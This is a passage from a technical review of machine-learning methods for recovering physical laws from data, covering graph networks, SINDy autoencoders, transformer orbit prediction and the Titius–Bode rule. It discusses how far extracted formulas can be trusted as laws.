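(0.021Δx − 0.077Δy) · m₂/r³

which has the right dependence on distance but contains only the mass of the body that exerts the pull. Tan and colleagues found the same gap in their own recovered laws and explain it. The edge function can compute an acceleration instead of a force, by leaving out the receiver's mass, and the node function then has nothing left to divide. Both versions predict the same motion.

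Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with SymTorch on four two-dimensional forces, again with simulated data. They added a variant, pruning, that starts with 100 message components and gradually switches off those that vary least. It recovered the right form in all eight cases they scored (two message components for each force), though one formula had lost a term and another had gained a small constant. They present pruning as a way to avoid having to know the system's number of dimensions, but as they describe it, pruning stops when the number of components matches the number of dimensions, which someone would seem to have to know. Their results also show how much the outcome can vary between attempts. In 2020 the KL penalty worked for the two-dimensional 1/r force and failed for 1/r², and in 2026 the reverse happened.

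For the charges, Cranmer and colleagues also built a version whose edge function outputs a single number, the energy of a pair. This version calculates the motion from the total energy using the standard equations of mechanics. From this network, Eureqa recovered 0.0019·q₁q₂/r, the correct form for two charges q₁ and q₂, plus terms that don't depend on distance and so don't affect the motion.

### A formula for dark matter

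In all these cases the researchers knew the answer beforehand. Cranmer and colleagues also studied a problem whose answer they didn't know. They used a simulation of the universe containing 215,854 halos, clumps of dark matter whose gravity gathers ordinary matter into galaxies. The network had to predict the overdensity δ around each halo, which is the amount by which the density of matter there exceeds the average, divided by the average. It had an edge between any two halos within about 150 million light years of each other.

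The L1 penalty left only one of the 100 message components in use, so a single number for each pair of halos was enough. The search then gave

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)

eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆ · dᵢⱼ)^C₇)

where Mᵢ is the mass of the halo, dᵢⱼ is its distance from halo j, and C₁ to C₇ are fitted constants. The second line adds up the neighbours' masses and gives less weight to distant ones. The fitted value of C₇ is about 20, so the weight hardly changes up to a certain distance and then collapses, and a neighbour twice as far away counts about a million times less. The first line divides the sum by an amount that grows with the halo's own mass.

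The new formula had an average error of 0.0882. A formula that cosmologists might write by hand, adding up all the mass within a fixed radius, had an error of 0.121, and guessing a constant gave 0.421. Because C₇ is so large, the new formula also comes close to adding up the mass within a radius, but the radius comes from the fit. The new formula's lower error may be partly due to its having seven constants rather than three. A variant that uses the halos' speeds instead of their masses had an error of 0.120, and may be more useful in practice because astronomers can observe speeds more directly.

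Cranmer and colleagues call the result a new law, but it rests on one simulation at one moment in time, and they left most of its physical interpretation to a later study. (They also tested it on halos withheld from training, which a later section covers.)

### Supplying more of the physics

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to the solar system, using 33 years of positions and velocities for 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. The data come from a NASA ephemeris, a table of positions that astronomers calculate by fitting orbits to observations using the known law of gravity. The data therefore follow Newton's law more closely than raw observations would.

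The masses were unknown to the network, which had to estimate one number per body while it learned the force. In return, the researchers built in a good deal of physics:

- Newton's second law, because the model divides the total message by the body's number to get its acceleration
- Newton's third law, because the model computes one message per pair and reverses its sign for the other body
- forces that act between pairs and add up
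- no preferred place, because the edge function receives only the displacement between two bodies
- no preferred direction, which random rotations of the data during training encouraged
- distances and forces on a logarithmic scale, in spherical coordinates

PySR tried over a hundred million formulas, and the highest score went to

F = −G·M₁M₂·**r**/r³

where **r** is the displacement between the bodies. This is Newton's law of gravitation, with a value of G close to the true one. The network's own orbits had drifted away from the real ones within months, while the formula's stayed closer. The masses improved too. In the network they were wrong by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the edge function with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The worst estimates were for bodies such as Venus, which has no moon. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration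 under gravity, so it shows only in the pull on other bodies.

A physics-informed network gets even more help, because its training error includes a penalty for violating a differential equation that the researchers already know. Tan and colleagues trained three such networks on ten data points each, then used each network to generate 5,000 points for the formula search.

| System | True solution | Formula from the network |
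|---|---|---|
| Heat in a rod | sin(3.142x) · e^(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t) |
| Wave on a string | sin(3.142x) · cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) · cos(2.105t) |
| Damped oscillator | 1.005 · e^(−2t) · cos(19.90t − 0.100) | e^(−2.000t) · cos(19.625t) |

The first two are very close. The third lacks the small shift of 0.100, and its frequency is 1.4% too low. An ordinary network with the same layers, trained on the same ten points, made much worse predictions. But the search was given the law, and for the oscillator it was also given the constants. It therefore found the solution of a known equation, not the equation itself, which is still useful when data are scarce.

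### Forces measured in a laboratory

Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023), in *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, studied a physical system whose exact forces nobody knew. They filmed 9 to 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, floating in an electrically charged gas (a dusty plasma). Three small networks, trained together, split each sphere's horizontal acceleration into the push from other spheres, the force of the surroundings and the drag of the gas. On recordings not used in training, the sum of the three matched the measured accelerations with an R² above 0.99.

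Errors in different networks could cancel and leave the total accurate. Yu and colleagues therefore calculated each sphere's mass twice, once from the drag and once from the forces between spheres. The two estimates agreed well.

They didn't search for a new formula. They fitted a known one to the learned force, the law for electric repulsion that the surrounding gas partly screens:

force = (A/ρ) · (1/ρ + 1/λ) · e^(−ρ/λ)

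Here ρ is the horizontal distance, A depends on the two charges, and λ is the screening length, which sets how quickly the force fades. The fit was good but had a systematic error, so the formula only approximates what the network had learned. The fitted λ was nearly three times as long for some pairs of large spheres as for small ones, although physicists usually assume that it depends only on the gas. Charge grew as mass to a power that ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and rose with the gas pressure, whereas in the simplest theory the power is 1/3.

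To check whether the method itself could have produced these results, Yu and colleagues ran it on a simulation in which the simple theory held. The method recovered the masses and charges correctly, which supports the finding about charge. But when the simulation included the trails of ions that form beneath the spheres, the method gave a screening length 35% too short, so λ needs more careful interpretation.

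### How much of the answer is built in

The main objection to this line of work is that the architecture already assumes the form of the answer. A graph network can represent little besides sums of pairwise contributions, which is also the form of Newtonian gravity. Lemos and colleagues also built in Newton's second and third laws, so they only had to find the masses and how the force depends on them and on distance.

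Lemos and colleagues accept much of this. They write that the rediscovery "was only possible through the use of inductive biases", and that their choice of coordinates made the learning easier. They reply that nobody can discover a theory without assumptions, since even writing down the law of a spring presupposes space, time and some framework of mechanics. They see the method as a tool for scientists who bring that knowledge to it, and its formulas as candidates for further experiments.

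The experiments with known forces support part of this reply. The same design gave different, correct formulas for springs, for 1/r and 1/r² forces, and for a force that switches off at short range, so the architecture alone doesn't determine the law. The transformer of Vafa and colleagues, which had no such structure, predicted orbits very well but yielded no single law. A likely reason, given by Tan and colleagues, is that without the right constraints a network may scatter pieces of one function over several components, leaving no component with a meaningful formula. The reply doesn't address the choices that people make by checking whether the known answer comes out, which they couldn't do with an unknown law.

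The plasma study shows both the value and the danger of building assumptions into a model. It assumed pairwise forces and drag proportional to speed, and still got results that contradicted standard theory. But it rightly did not assume Newton's third law. When one sphere floated higher than another of almost the same size, the force on the upper one was up to twice the force on the lower, because the trail of ions beneath the upper sphere attracts the lower one. The model of Lemos and colleagues could not have represented this, because it makes the two forces equal and opposite by construction.

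## Learning the right variables and the equations together

In the experiments with forces, the researchers gave the network positions, masses and charges, which are the quantities in which the laws of motion are short. Instruments often record something else. A camera pointed at a pendulum records the brightness of thousands of pixels. In suitable units, the pendulum's angle z and its speed v = dz/dt obey

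dv/dt = −sin z

but the brightness of one pixel, which changes only when the pendulum passes in front of it, obeys no such short equation. Astronomers had a similar problem for more than a thousand years, because the paths of the planets look complicated from the Earth and simple from the Sun. A formula search can therefore fail just because it has the wrong variables.

### Choosing terms from a library

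If researchers already have the right variables, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) is a quick way to find the equations. Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz published it in 2016. It uses a fixed list of candidate terms, called the library, instead of searching through all possible formulas. It assumes that each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of a few terms from the library.

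The Lorenz system is the usual example:

dz₁/dt = 10(z₂ − z₁)

dz₂/dt = z₁(28 − z₃) − z₂

dz₃/dt = z₁z₂ − (8/3)z₃

A library of all products up to degree three contains the constant 1, the three variables, six products of two variables (such as z₁z₃ and z₂²) and ten products of three. That makes 20 terms per equation and 60 coefficients across the three equations. The true equations have seven terms when multiplied out, so the other 53 coefficients should be zero.

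SINDy first fits all 60 coefficients by least squares. With real data, almost none is exactly zero, so SINDy deletes every term whose coefficient is below a chosen threshold, refits the rest, and repeats until no remaining coefficient is below the threshold. Each fit is fast because the unknown coefficients only multiply known quantities.

SINDy is fast, but it can't find a term missing from its library, so with a library of polynomials it can only approximate −sin z, for example by −z + z³/6. It also needs rates of change, which are hard to estimate from noisy data. If two readings taken 0.02 seconds apart are each wrong by up to 0.01, the estimated rate can be wrong by as much as 1 unit per second.

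The library also grows quickly. For n variables, it has (n + 3)!/(3!·n!) terms up to degree three. With 128 measured channels instead of three variables, that is 366,145 terms per equation, or about 47 million coefficients in total. The deeper problem, which a faster computer wouldn't solve, is that the equations may not be short when written in those 128 channels.

### Training the coordinates and the equations at once

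Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, combined SINDy with an autoencoder. This is a network in two halves. The encoder φ compresses the measurements x into a few numbers, z = φ(x), called latent coordinates, and the decoder ψ reconstructs x from z. An ordinary autoencoder has no reason to choose coordinates that follow short equations. Champion and colleagues therefore trained the network's weights together with a table of SINDy coefficients, Ξ, to minimise

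‖x − ψ(z)‖² + λ₁‖dx/dt − ψ′(z)·Θ(z)Ξ‖² + λ₂‖φ′(x)·dx/dt − Θ(z)Ξ‖² + λ₃‖Ξ‖₁

Here Θ(z) is the library, so Θ(z)Ξ is z's rate of change according to the equations. The derivatives of the encoder and decoder, φ′ and ψ′, convert rates of change from one set of variables to the other. The λs set how much each term counts.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The λ₂ term compares the equations' prediction with the actual rate of change of the latent coordinates z. On its own, this term could be reduced a millionfold by making z a thousand times smaller, without improving the equations. The λ₁ term prevents this by converting the prediction back into the measured variables and comparing it with the measured rates. In the Lorenz experiment, λ₂ was zero. The last term is an L1 penalty on the coefficients, like the one on the graph network's messages.

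Every 500 passes through the data, the program also permanently deletes any coefficient smaller than 0.1. The penalty makes the surviving coefficients slightly too small, so the program drops it for the last 1,000 passes.

Champion and colleagues ran the method ten times on each of three simulated systems. They built the 128 Lorenz channels by mixing the three true variables and their cubes. The reaction-diffusion data are images of a rotating spiral wave, and the pendulum data are a synthetic video.

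| Data | Measured values | Latent coordinates | Equations found in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 128 | 3 | 7 terms in two runs, 10 or 11 in three, 15 or more in five |
| Reaction-diffusion | 10,000 | 2 | linear oscillation in three, nonlinear in six, a three-term model in one |
| Pendulum | 2,601 | 1 | correct equation in five, linear oscillation in one, two-term equations in four |

The five correct pendulum runs also had the lowest errors, so a researcher could have identified them without knowing the answer. On the Lorenz data, the two ten-term models had the lowest errors, but Champion and colleagues highlighted a seven-term model because it was shorter and still very accurate. In all three cases they chose the number of latent coordinates in advance, and the pendulum library already contained a sine. They also say the method requires nearly noise-free data.

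### Why the equations can look wrong

The highlighted Lorenz model is

dz₁/dt = −10.0z₁ − 10.9z₂

dz₂/dt = −0.9z₂ + 9.6z₁z₃

dz₃/dt = −7.1 − 2.7z₃ − 3.1z₁z₂

This doesn't look like the Lorenz system. It has a constant in the third equation and no z₁ term in the second. But if z₁ = w₁, z₂ = −0.917w₂ and z₃ = 0.524w₃ − 2.665, it becomes

dw₁/dt = −10.0w₁ + 10.0w₂

dw₂/dt = 27.7w₁ − 0.9w₂ − 5.5w₁w₃

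dw₃/dt = −2.7w₃ + 5.5w₁w₂

Multiplying all three variables by 5.5 then changes both coefficients of 5.5 to 1, which leaves the Lorenz equations with slightly wrong constants. Champion and colleagues could find this change of variables because they knew they were looking for the Lorenz equations. A preference for short equations would not have led them to it, because both versions have seven terms.

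An autoencoder's latent coordinates aren't unique, much as a graph network's messages could be mixtures of forces. The decoder can undo any reversible transformation of the coordinates, but the equations in the new coordinates may be longer, or just as short but misleading. For example, if a quantity z decays according to dz/dt = −z, its reciprocal w = 1/z grows exponentially, according to dw/dt = w. To tell whether the measured quantity is growing or decaying, a reader also needs to know how the variable in the equation relates to the measurements.

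The library removes some of this freedom. A polynomial remains a polynomial when its variables are shifted or stretched, so a polynomial library allows both Lorenz versions. But the pendulum's −sin z keeps its form only if z is in radians. If z were twice the angle, the equation would need sin(z/2), which wasn't in the library. This is probably why the successful pendulum runs gave the textbook equation directly.

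Even with fixed coordinates, different equations can fit the same data. For example, the equations dz₁/dt = z₂ and dz₂/dt = −z₁ can move a point round a circle of radius 1. Multiplying both right-hand sides by z₁² + z₂² doesn't change the motion on that circle, because the factor equals 1 there. On a larger circle, the point would have the same period under the original equations but a shorter one under the multiplied equations. The spiral-wave data came from one simulation with one starting state, which may be why linear and nonlinear oscillations fitted them about equally well.

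A smooth, reversible change of variables preserves the number of variables, the period of a repeating motion, and whether a system at rest returns to rest after a small push. These properties are safer to interpret than the individual terms of the learned equations, which can change with the choice of variables.

### The Lorenz experiment in SymTorch

Tan and colleagues used no library. They mixed the three Lorenz variables into ten channels with a random linear map, and trained a linear encoder together with a small network that predicts how the latent coordinates change. They then ran PySR on the small network. The first of the three formulas was

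(−0.14x₂ + 11.59)(x₂ − x₀) + (0.82x₁ + 4.16)(0.50x₂ + 0.61x₀ + x₁ + 7.09) − 34.48

where x₀, x₁ and x₂ are the latent coordinates. Multiplied out, it has nine terms, whereas no Lorenz equation has more than three. That alone doesn't make it wrong. Training gave the encoder no reason to choose coordinates with short equations, and in an arbitrary linear mixture each Lorenz equation can have up to ten terms.

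The other two formulas contain cubic terms, such as −0.01x₁x₂². The Lorenz equations have no terms above quadratic, and a linear change of coordinates can't create any. The formulas are therefore not an exact copy of the Lorenz system in other coordinates. Tan and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to the arbitrary coordinates and partly to the network, which had learned the dynamics imperfectly. When they mapped the simulated motion back, it still had the Lorenz system's characteristic two lobes.

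These inexact formulas beat the network on average over 200 new trajectories. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted its single training trajectory. However, the network did better than the formulas on the second half of that trajectory, which it had not seen in training, with a mean squared error of 8.2 against 15.7. It was therefore probably weak in states that the long trajectory rarely or never reached, where some of the 200 random starting points lay. The formulas had an advantage there because the search allowed only addition, subtraction and multiplication, the same operations that make up the Lorenz equations. The result is good evidence that distillation can improve predictions in unfamiliar states, even when the formulas it produces differ from the true equations.

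### Counting the variables in a video

In both Lorenz experiments, the researchers already knew that three coordinates were enough. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to work out the number of coordinates needed from video alone. A single frame of their pendulum video contains 49,152 numbers but doesn't show how fast the pendulum is moving, so they trained a network to predict the next two frames from the previous two, through a bottleneck of 64 or 8,192 numbers.

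They then used distances between data points to estimate how many independent variables underlie those numbers. If points are spread along a line, doubling the radius around one of them takes in about twice as many neighbours. On a surface it takes in about four times as many, and in d dimensions about 2ᵈ times, so the growth in neighbours gives d. The method correctly found four variables for a rigid double pendulum (two angles and two speeds) and six for one with an elastic arm.

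These successes are a little less impressive than they look because Chen and colleagues rounded each estimate to the nearest even number, reasoning that positions and speeds come in pairs. Any raw estimate between three and five would have counted as four. The pairing is also an assumption about mechanics, and it is harder to justify for their videos of flames and a lava lamp, where the correct number is unknown. A follow-up, *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), rounds to the nearest whole number instead.

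Once they had the number, Chen and colleagues trained a second autoencoder to compress the 64 or 8,192 numbers to that many variables. Training the first network with such a small bottleneck had failed. The new variables gave much more stable long-range predictions, but they had no obvious meaning, and the method produced no equations for them. Another small network, trained on labelled examples, could recover the single pendulum's angle from the variables to within about 6 degrees.

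The approach assumes that the camera captures everything that matters. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) states that every state of the system must produce a distinct observation. If part of the system is out of view, two different states can look the same.

### Noise, missing measurements and uniqueness

One remedy for noise is to fit many models and compare them. *Ensemble-SINDy* (2022) does this with bagging, which repeats a fit on random resamples of the data. Terms that appear in most fits are more believable than terms that appear in only a few. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) instead extends the design of Champion and colleagues with a network that separates noise from signal.

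*Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics and Koopman operators with Shallow Recurrent Decoder* (Gao, Williams and Kutz, 2026) deals with missing measurements. Its network reconstructs the whole scene from the recent history of a few sensors. This history can make up for missing sensors because events elsewhere eventually affect the sensor locations. The method also avoids estimating rates of change. It uses the SINDy equations to move the latent coordinates forward in small steps, then compares the result with the coordinates the network computes from the next measurements.

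The network used 200 of the 400,000 pixels in an 11-second video of water flowing past a cylinder. It produced a nonlinear model with four variables, and a version restricted to linear equations produced a model with six. Gao and colleagues present both as new models of this flow. The nonlinear model predicted the video better, with an error of 0.030 against 0.053 for the linear one. Here too, the same recording led to two very different sets of equations.

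They also filmed a rod swinging on a nail. For this they report

dv/dt = −10.87 sin z + 0.48 sin v + 0.17v² − 0.06v³

and interpret the terms in v as complicated friction. Over the last 75 frames, the model's prediction error was about a third of that of the best competing method. Gao and colleagues claim to beat the leading methods on every metric, but over the first 100 frames four of the seven competitors had lower errors.

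The equation is also doubtful as a law of friction. When the rod is nearly still, sin v is close to v and the last two terms are negligible, so the equation reduces to dv/dt = −10.87z + 0.48v. Because 0.48v has a positive coefficient, it pushes the rod in the direction it is already moving. According to the equation, a rod hanging almost at rest would swing more and more widely, whereas a real one would stop. Changing coordinates cannot remove this error, because it does not affect whether the rod is stable at rest. The formula may describe the swings in the video well, but it fails for slower ones.

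Better data can't always determine which equation is right. Morina, Scholl and Holler (2026), in *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data*, study networks built from fractions of polynomials and chosen functions such as sines. They prove that if such a network can express a law that fits the system, then with complete, noise-free measurements the method finds a fitting law with the smallest penalty for complexity. That law is certain to be the true one only if no other law could have produced the same measurements.

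Morina and colleagues also cite a recent result that, in general, researchers can discover a system's equations from data only if the system is chaotic. Many different equations can fit the single loop that a periodic system repeats, whereas a chaotic system keeps reaching new states. The Lorenz system is chaotic, so it is a favourable test for all these methods.

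## Whether success on new kinds of data shows that a formula is a law

When several equations fit the same recording, researchers can collect data of a different kind and see which equations still hold. The case for an extracted formula often rests on a test like this. The argument runs:

1. A true law holds beyond the data in which someone found it.
2. A formula that merely fits those data rarely does.
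3. This formula held on new data.
4. So it is probably a law.

How probable depends on a ratio:

odds after the test = odds before × P(success if it is a law) / P(success if it is a mere fit)

Suppose a physicist thinks a new formula has a 10% chance of being a law, and a law would pass her test 95% of the time. If formulas that merely fit the earlier data pass 5% of the time, a success raises the chance to 68%. If they pass half the time, a success raises it only to 17%. She therefore needs to know how often such formulas pass, and she can't learn that from a single success.

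A test on new kinds of data is sometimes very easy to pass. The Earth-only pendulum formula T = 2.006√L would pass a test with longer cords on Earth, although it fails on the Moon. Gravity is the same in the longer-cord test as in the original timings, so the test cannot show that g is missing from the formula.

True laws can also appear to fail. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path that astronomers calculated from Newton's law of gravitation. Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the discrepancy. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but that planet did not exist, and the discrepancy was resolved only when general relativity corrected Newton's law. So a failed prediction can mean that the law is false,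 that it holds only within a limited range, or that the calculation left something out.

### The Titius–Bode rule

Neptune was less kind to another formula. In 1766 Johann Titius described a pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun, and Johann Bode made it famous a few years later. With the Earth's distance as the unit, the rule is

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ᵐ

where m is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars, 4 for Jupiter and 5 for Saturn. Mercury gets 0.4, without the second term. The rule fitted all six known planets to within about 5%, but it left a gap at m = 3. Astronomers then found three more bodies:

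| Body | Year found | Predicted distance | Actual distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus | 1781 | 19.6 | 19.2 | 2% |
| Ceres | 1801 | 2.8 | 2.77 | 1% |
| Neptune | 1846 | 38.8 | 30.1 | 29% |

In 1801 the evidence for the rule looked strong. Uranus fit it despite lying twice as far out as any planet in the original data, and Ceres had turned up in the gap that Bode had urged astronomers to search. The rule's distances roughly double from one to the next. If planets lay at random distances on a logarithmic scale, each would have about one chance in seven of falling within 5% of one of the rule's distances, and two in a row would do so about once in fifty times.

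That calculation assumes that a planet could be anywhere, and the verdict on the rule depends heavily on that assumption. Hayes and Tremaine review the dispute in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*. In 1969 the statistician I. J. Good also assumed random distances on a logarithmic scale, and got a ratio of between 300 and 700 in favour of a real law. Critics assumed instead that the gaps between planets grow with distance from the Sun, and got a ratio of about 1, which favours neither side. Hayes and Tremaine reject that assumption too, because it has no physical basis and stable systems rarely satisfy it.

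They generated random planetary systems, kept those that met criteria for stability, and checked how well these fitted rules like Bode's. According to *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems* (2023), they concluded that the stable systems generally fitted better than purely random ones, and about as well as some real systems, including ours. Planets that orbit too close together disturb one another, so those in stable systems are spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. A rule of steady doubling can then predict the next planet's distance reasonably well, although nothing makes the distances double. This undermines the second premise, because a formula that merely fitted the known planets had a good chance of predicting new ones too.

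People kept trying to repair the rule after Neptune failed to fit it. In 1913 Mary Blagg replaced the factor of 2 with 1.7275 and added a correction curve drawn from the known distances. Her version put Neptune at 30.13, but she already knew where Neptune was. Forty years later Archie Roy noted that six bodies discovered since 1913 all lay close to her predictions. But four of them shared places in the sequence with bodies she already knew about. Only the other two really tested her formula, and it missed each by about 6%.

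Planets around other stars allowed a larger test. Other researchers had used a generalised version of the rule to predict 97 undiscovered planets in 56 systems. Huang and Bakos (2014), in *Testing the Titius-Bode law predictions for Kepler multi-planet systems*, searched for them in three and a half years of data from the Kepler space telescope and found five candidates near the predicted periods. Some of the others may exist but be too small to detect or never pass in front of their star as seen from Earth. Even so, Huang and Bakos call the rule's predictive power questionable. Ninety-seven predictions made before anyone looked are a much better test than two, because one lucky success or one excused failure hardly changes the overall result.

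### The withheld halos

Cranmer and colleagues put their dark-matter formula, which predicts the density of matter around a halo, through a similar trial. They withheld every halo where the overdensity exceeded 1, meaning that the surroundings were more than twice as dense as average. These made up 20% of the data. They trained a new graph network on the rest, and the formula search returned an expression of the same form as before. They fitted its constants to the same 80% of halos, then compared the average errors of the network and the formula:

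| | Halos in the training data | Withheld dense halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network was more accurate than the formula on familiar halos, but its error more than doubled on the dense ones, while the formula's rose by only 10%. The formula's constants also changed little. The exponent that sets how sharply a neighbour's influence cuts off rose from 20.3 to 21.3, and the other six constants changed by less than 5%.

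The result is good evidence that the formula extrapolates better than the network it came from. One likely reason is that this kind of network's output continues in straight lines beyond its training data, as the pendulum network's did. The formula also has seven constants, while the network has many thousands of weights, so the formula had less room to fit peculiarities of the training halos.

The test is much weaker evidence that the formula is a law. The dense halos were new only in their density. They came from the same simulation as the other halos, at the same moment in cosmic history and under the same physical constants, so anything peculiar to that simulated universe was present in both groups. Other simulations in the same public collection would have allowed a harder test.

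Cranmer and colleagues also did not report how other formulas did on the withheld halos. Their comparison formula, which adds up the mass within a fixed radius, was less accurate on the full data, but its error might also have risen very little on the withheld halos. The quantity to be predicted, δ, is the density of matter smoothed over a region around each halo, and adding up nearby halo masses comes close to measuring that density directly in both crowded and empty regions. A formula could therefore hold in both because of how δ is defined, without describing any process by which matter clusters.

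(The paper's figures also leave some room for doubt about small differences. Averaged over all halos, the formula's two errors come to about 0.083. When the researchers fitted the same formula to all the halos at once, its error was 0.0882, though a fit to all the data should do at least as well. They may have minimised a different measure of error or used different samples.)

The true law of the Lorenz system is known, and the formulas that Tan and colleagues found for it were wrong even though they extrapolated better than their network. The solar-system study by Lemos and colleagues is more convincing on this point, but mainly because its formula matched a law that physicists had already confirmed in many other ways.

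### Accurate orbits and no law

Success on new cases is even weaker evidence if a network can also succeed on them without having found a law. The best-known example is Vafa and colleagues' transformer, a network of 109 million weights that predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly. Even a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of that of a baseline that assumes the planet does not move.

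Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should apply it when learning a new task from a few examples. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future depends only on its current state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. So they made up 100 small tasks in which the right answer was a simple function of that state, trained the network further on each, and compared its answers on other orbits. A network that relied on the state would give similar answers for orbits in nearly the same state. This network often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

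For the test on gravity, they trained the network to output the strength of the force, using 9,000 systems of one planet and one sun. They also gave it two correct force readings from each of the 1,000 test systems. Since the masses don't change within a system, the network only had to learn how the force varies with distance. Even with this help, the forces it predicted led to a different wrong formula in each of the five samples.

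The network's force predictions probably followed no short formula, and each search returned whichever formula happened to fit its sample slightly better. Vafa and colleagues conclude instead that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. They call the samples "galaxies", but each was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, and all the forces came from the same trained network. One network computes one function, so it can't contain five laws of force for five random draws. Under either explanation, the network had not learned to apply Newton's law.

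When Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, instead of light planets around a heavy sun, the search again failed to recover Newton's law and returned m₁/eʳ. The search did recover the law from the forces predicted by a model that received the true state. But that model averaged the forces at the two most similar states in the training data, so it didn't need the law either. The comparison shows that the search could find Newton's law in good force predictions, but not that a model must encode the law to produce them.

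### Bins, noise and a short memory

Liu and colleagues replied that the transformer had failed for specific, fixable reasons, starting with how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, random at the start of training. The lists for neighbouring bins were therefore initially no more alike than those for distant bins, and the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

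The network learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear formula to recover each coordinate from the trained network's lists of numbers, they got an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. A network that doesn't represent positions accurately will have difficulty computing a distance, let alone a force that depends on the distance squared.

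The trouble was having too many bins for the amount of data, and not that the bins were too coarse. On a simpler problem, a point that swings back and forth along a line, Liu and colleagues found that the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training positions. Ten times as many bins need about fourteen times as much data for an equally good map. Very few bins would make the predictions too crude, so the best number lies in between.

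Supplying the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues traced the poorer results to accumulated errors. To predict a long orbit, the network has to continue from its own slightly wrong outputs, and the predicted planet soon falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with such errors. Ordinary numbers then gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data they tried.

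These repairs still didn't produce Newton's law. For that, Liu and colleagues also had to limit the network to two past positions. A standard approximation for motion in small time steps explains why two might work:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Given two positions, the network has every term on the right side of the equation except the acceleration, which it must compute from the planet's position. If it has a hundred positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to them and extend the curve.

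The reply makes it hard to argue that transformers in general can't learn Newtonian forces, but it doesn't overturn the original result, partly because the problem was simpler. Vafa and colleagues used systems of up to ten planets, with different masses and two lengths of time step. Liu and colleagues used one planet, one time step and a sun whose mass never changed, so their network could learn how force depends on distance but not how it depends on mass. They also looked for forces inside the network instead of repeating the test on new tasks, and they didn't extract a formula. They chose the limit of two positions because they knew that Newton's laws concern acceleration. Someone studying an unknown system might not know how much of the past to let the network use.

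Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network of the Newtonian kind could predict situations very different from its training data. They did not test this, but the case of Uranus suggests how to. An ellipse fitted to the planet's past positions would have become inaccurate as Neptune pulled it off course, and would not have revealed the cause. A fair test would train both networks on single planets, then add a second planet massive enough to disturb the first, and give each network any extra inputs it needed.

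### Deriving a formula from theory

Astronomers trust Kepler's laws more than Bode's rule largely because they can derive Kepler's laws from theory. The 2026 review *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that many expressions may fit a small or noisy dataset equally well, but few also agree with established theory. Two programs try to use this difference.

*AI Descartes* (Cornelio and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for checking formulas against accepted theory. A program uses symbolic regression to find candidate formulas, then passes them to an automated theorem prover with a list of axioms that state the theory. The prover tries to show that a candidate follows from the axioms or contradicts them. If it can do neither, the program measures how far the candidate is from a formula that does follow. Cornelio and colleagues used the method to recover Kepler's third law, which relates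 a planet's period to its distance from the Sun. They also applied it to Langmuir's equation for the amount of gas that sticks to a surface, where the axioms contain coefficients that vary between materials.

If data are scarce, a search done in this order may never propose the right formula. AI-Hilbert, which Cory-Wright and colleagues describe in *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (2023), uses the data and the axioms at the same time. It works with laws expressible as polynomials and returns a certificate that lets anyone check the derivation.

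Kepler's third law for a small planet in a circular orbit shows what such a certificate can look like. Let r be the radius of the orbit, T the period, ω the angular speed and M the mass of the Sun. There are two axioms. Gravity must supply exactly the acceleration that keeps the planet on its circle, so GM − ω²r³ = 0. The planet must complete one turn in each period, so ωT − 2π = 0. The certificate is

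GM·T² − 4π²r³ = T² · (GM − ω²r³) + r³(ωT + 2π) · (ωT − 2π)

A reader can confirm this by multiplying out the right-hand side. Each axiom makes one of the terms on the right zero, so the left-hand side must also be zero, which gives Kepler's law, T² = 4π²r³/(GM). A formula in which T grows as r to the power 1.49 might fit slightly noisy measurements just as well, but no certificate exists for it. Bode's rule has no certificate either, because GM = ω²r³ allows a planet at any distance if it moves at the right speed.

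Deriving a formula from axioms can justify using it far beyond the measurements, because all the evidence for the axioms then supports the formula too. But mistakes in the axioms can also make the formula wrong. Cory-Wright and colleagues accept that a valid formula may contradict the literature if there is extraordinary experimental evidence against the literature. The spheres in the dusty plasma exert unequal forces on each other, so a program with Newton's third law among its axioms would have rejected the correct description. Derivation is therefore most useful for formulas that extend a trusted theory, and least useful for those that would replace it. It also offers little help with something like the dark-matter formula until someone states axioms from which such a formula could follow.

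### Conserved quantities and new tasks

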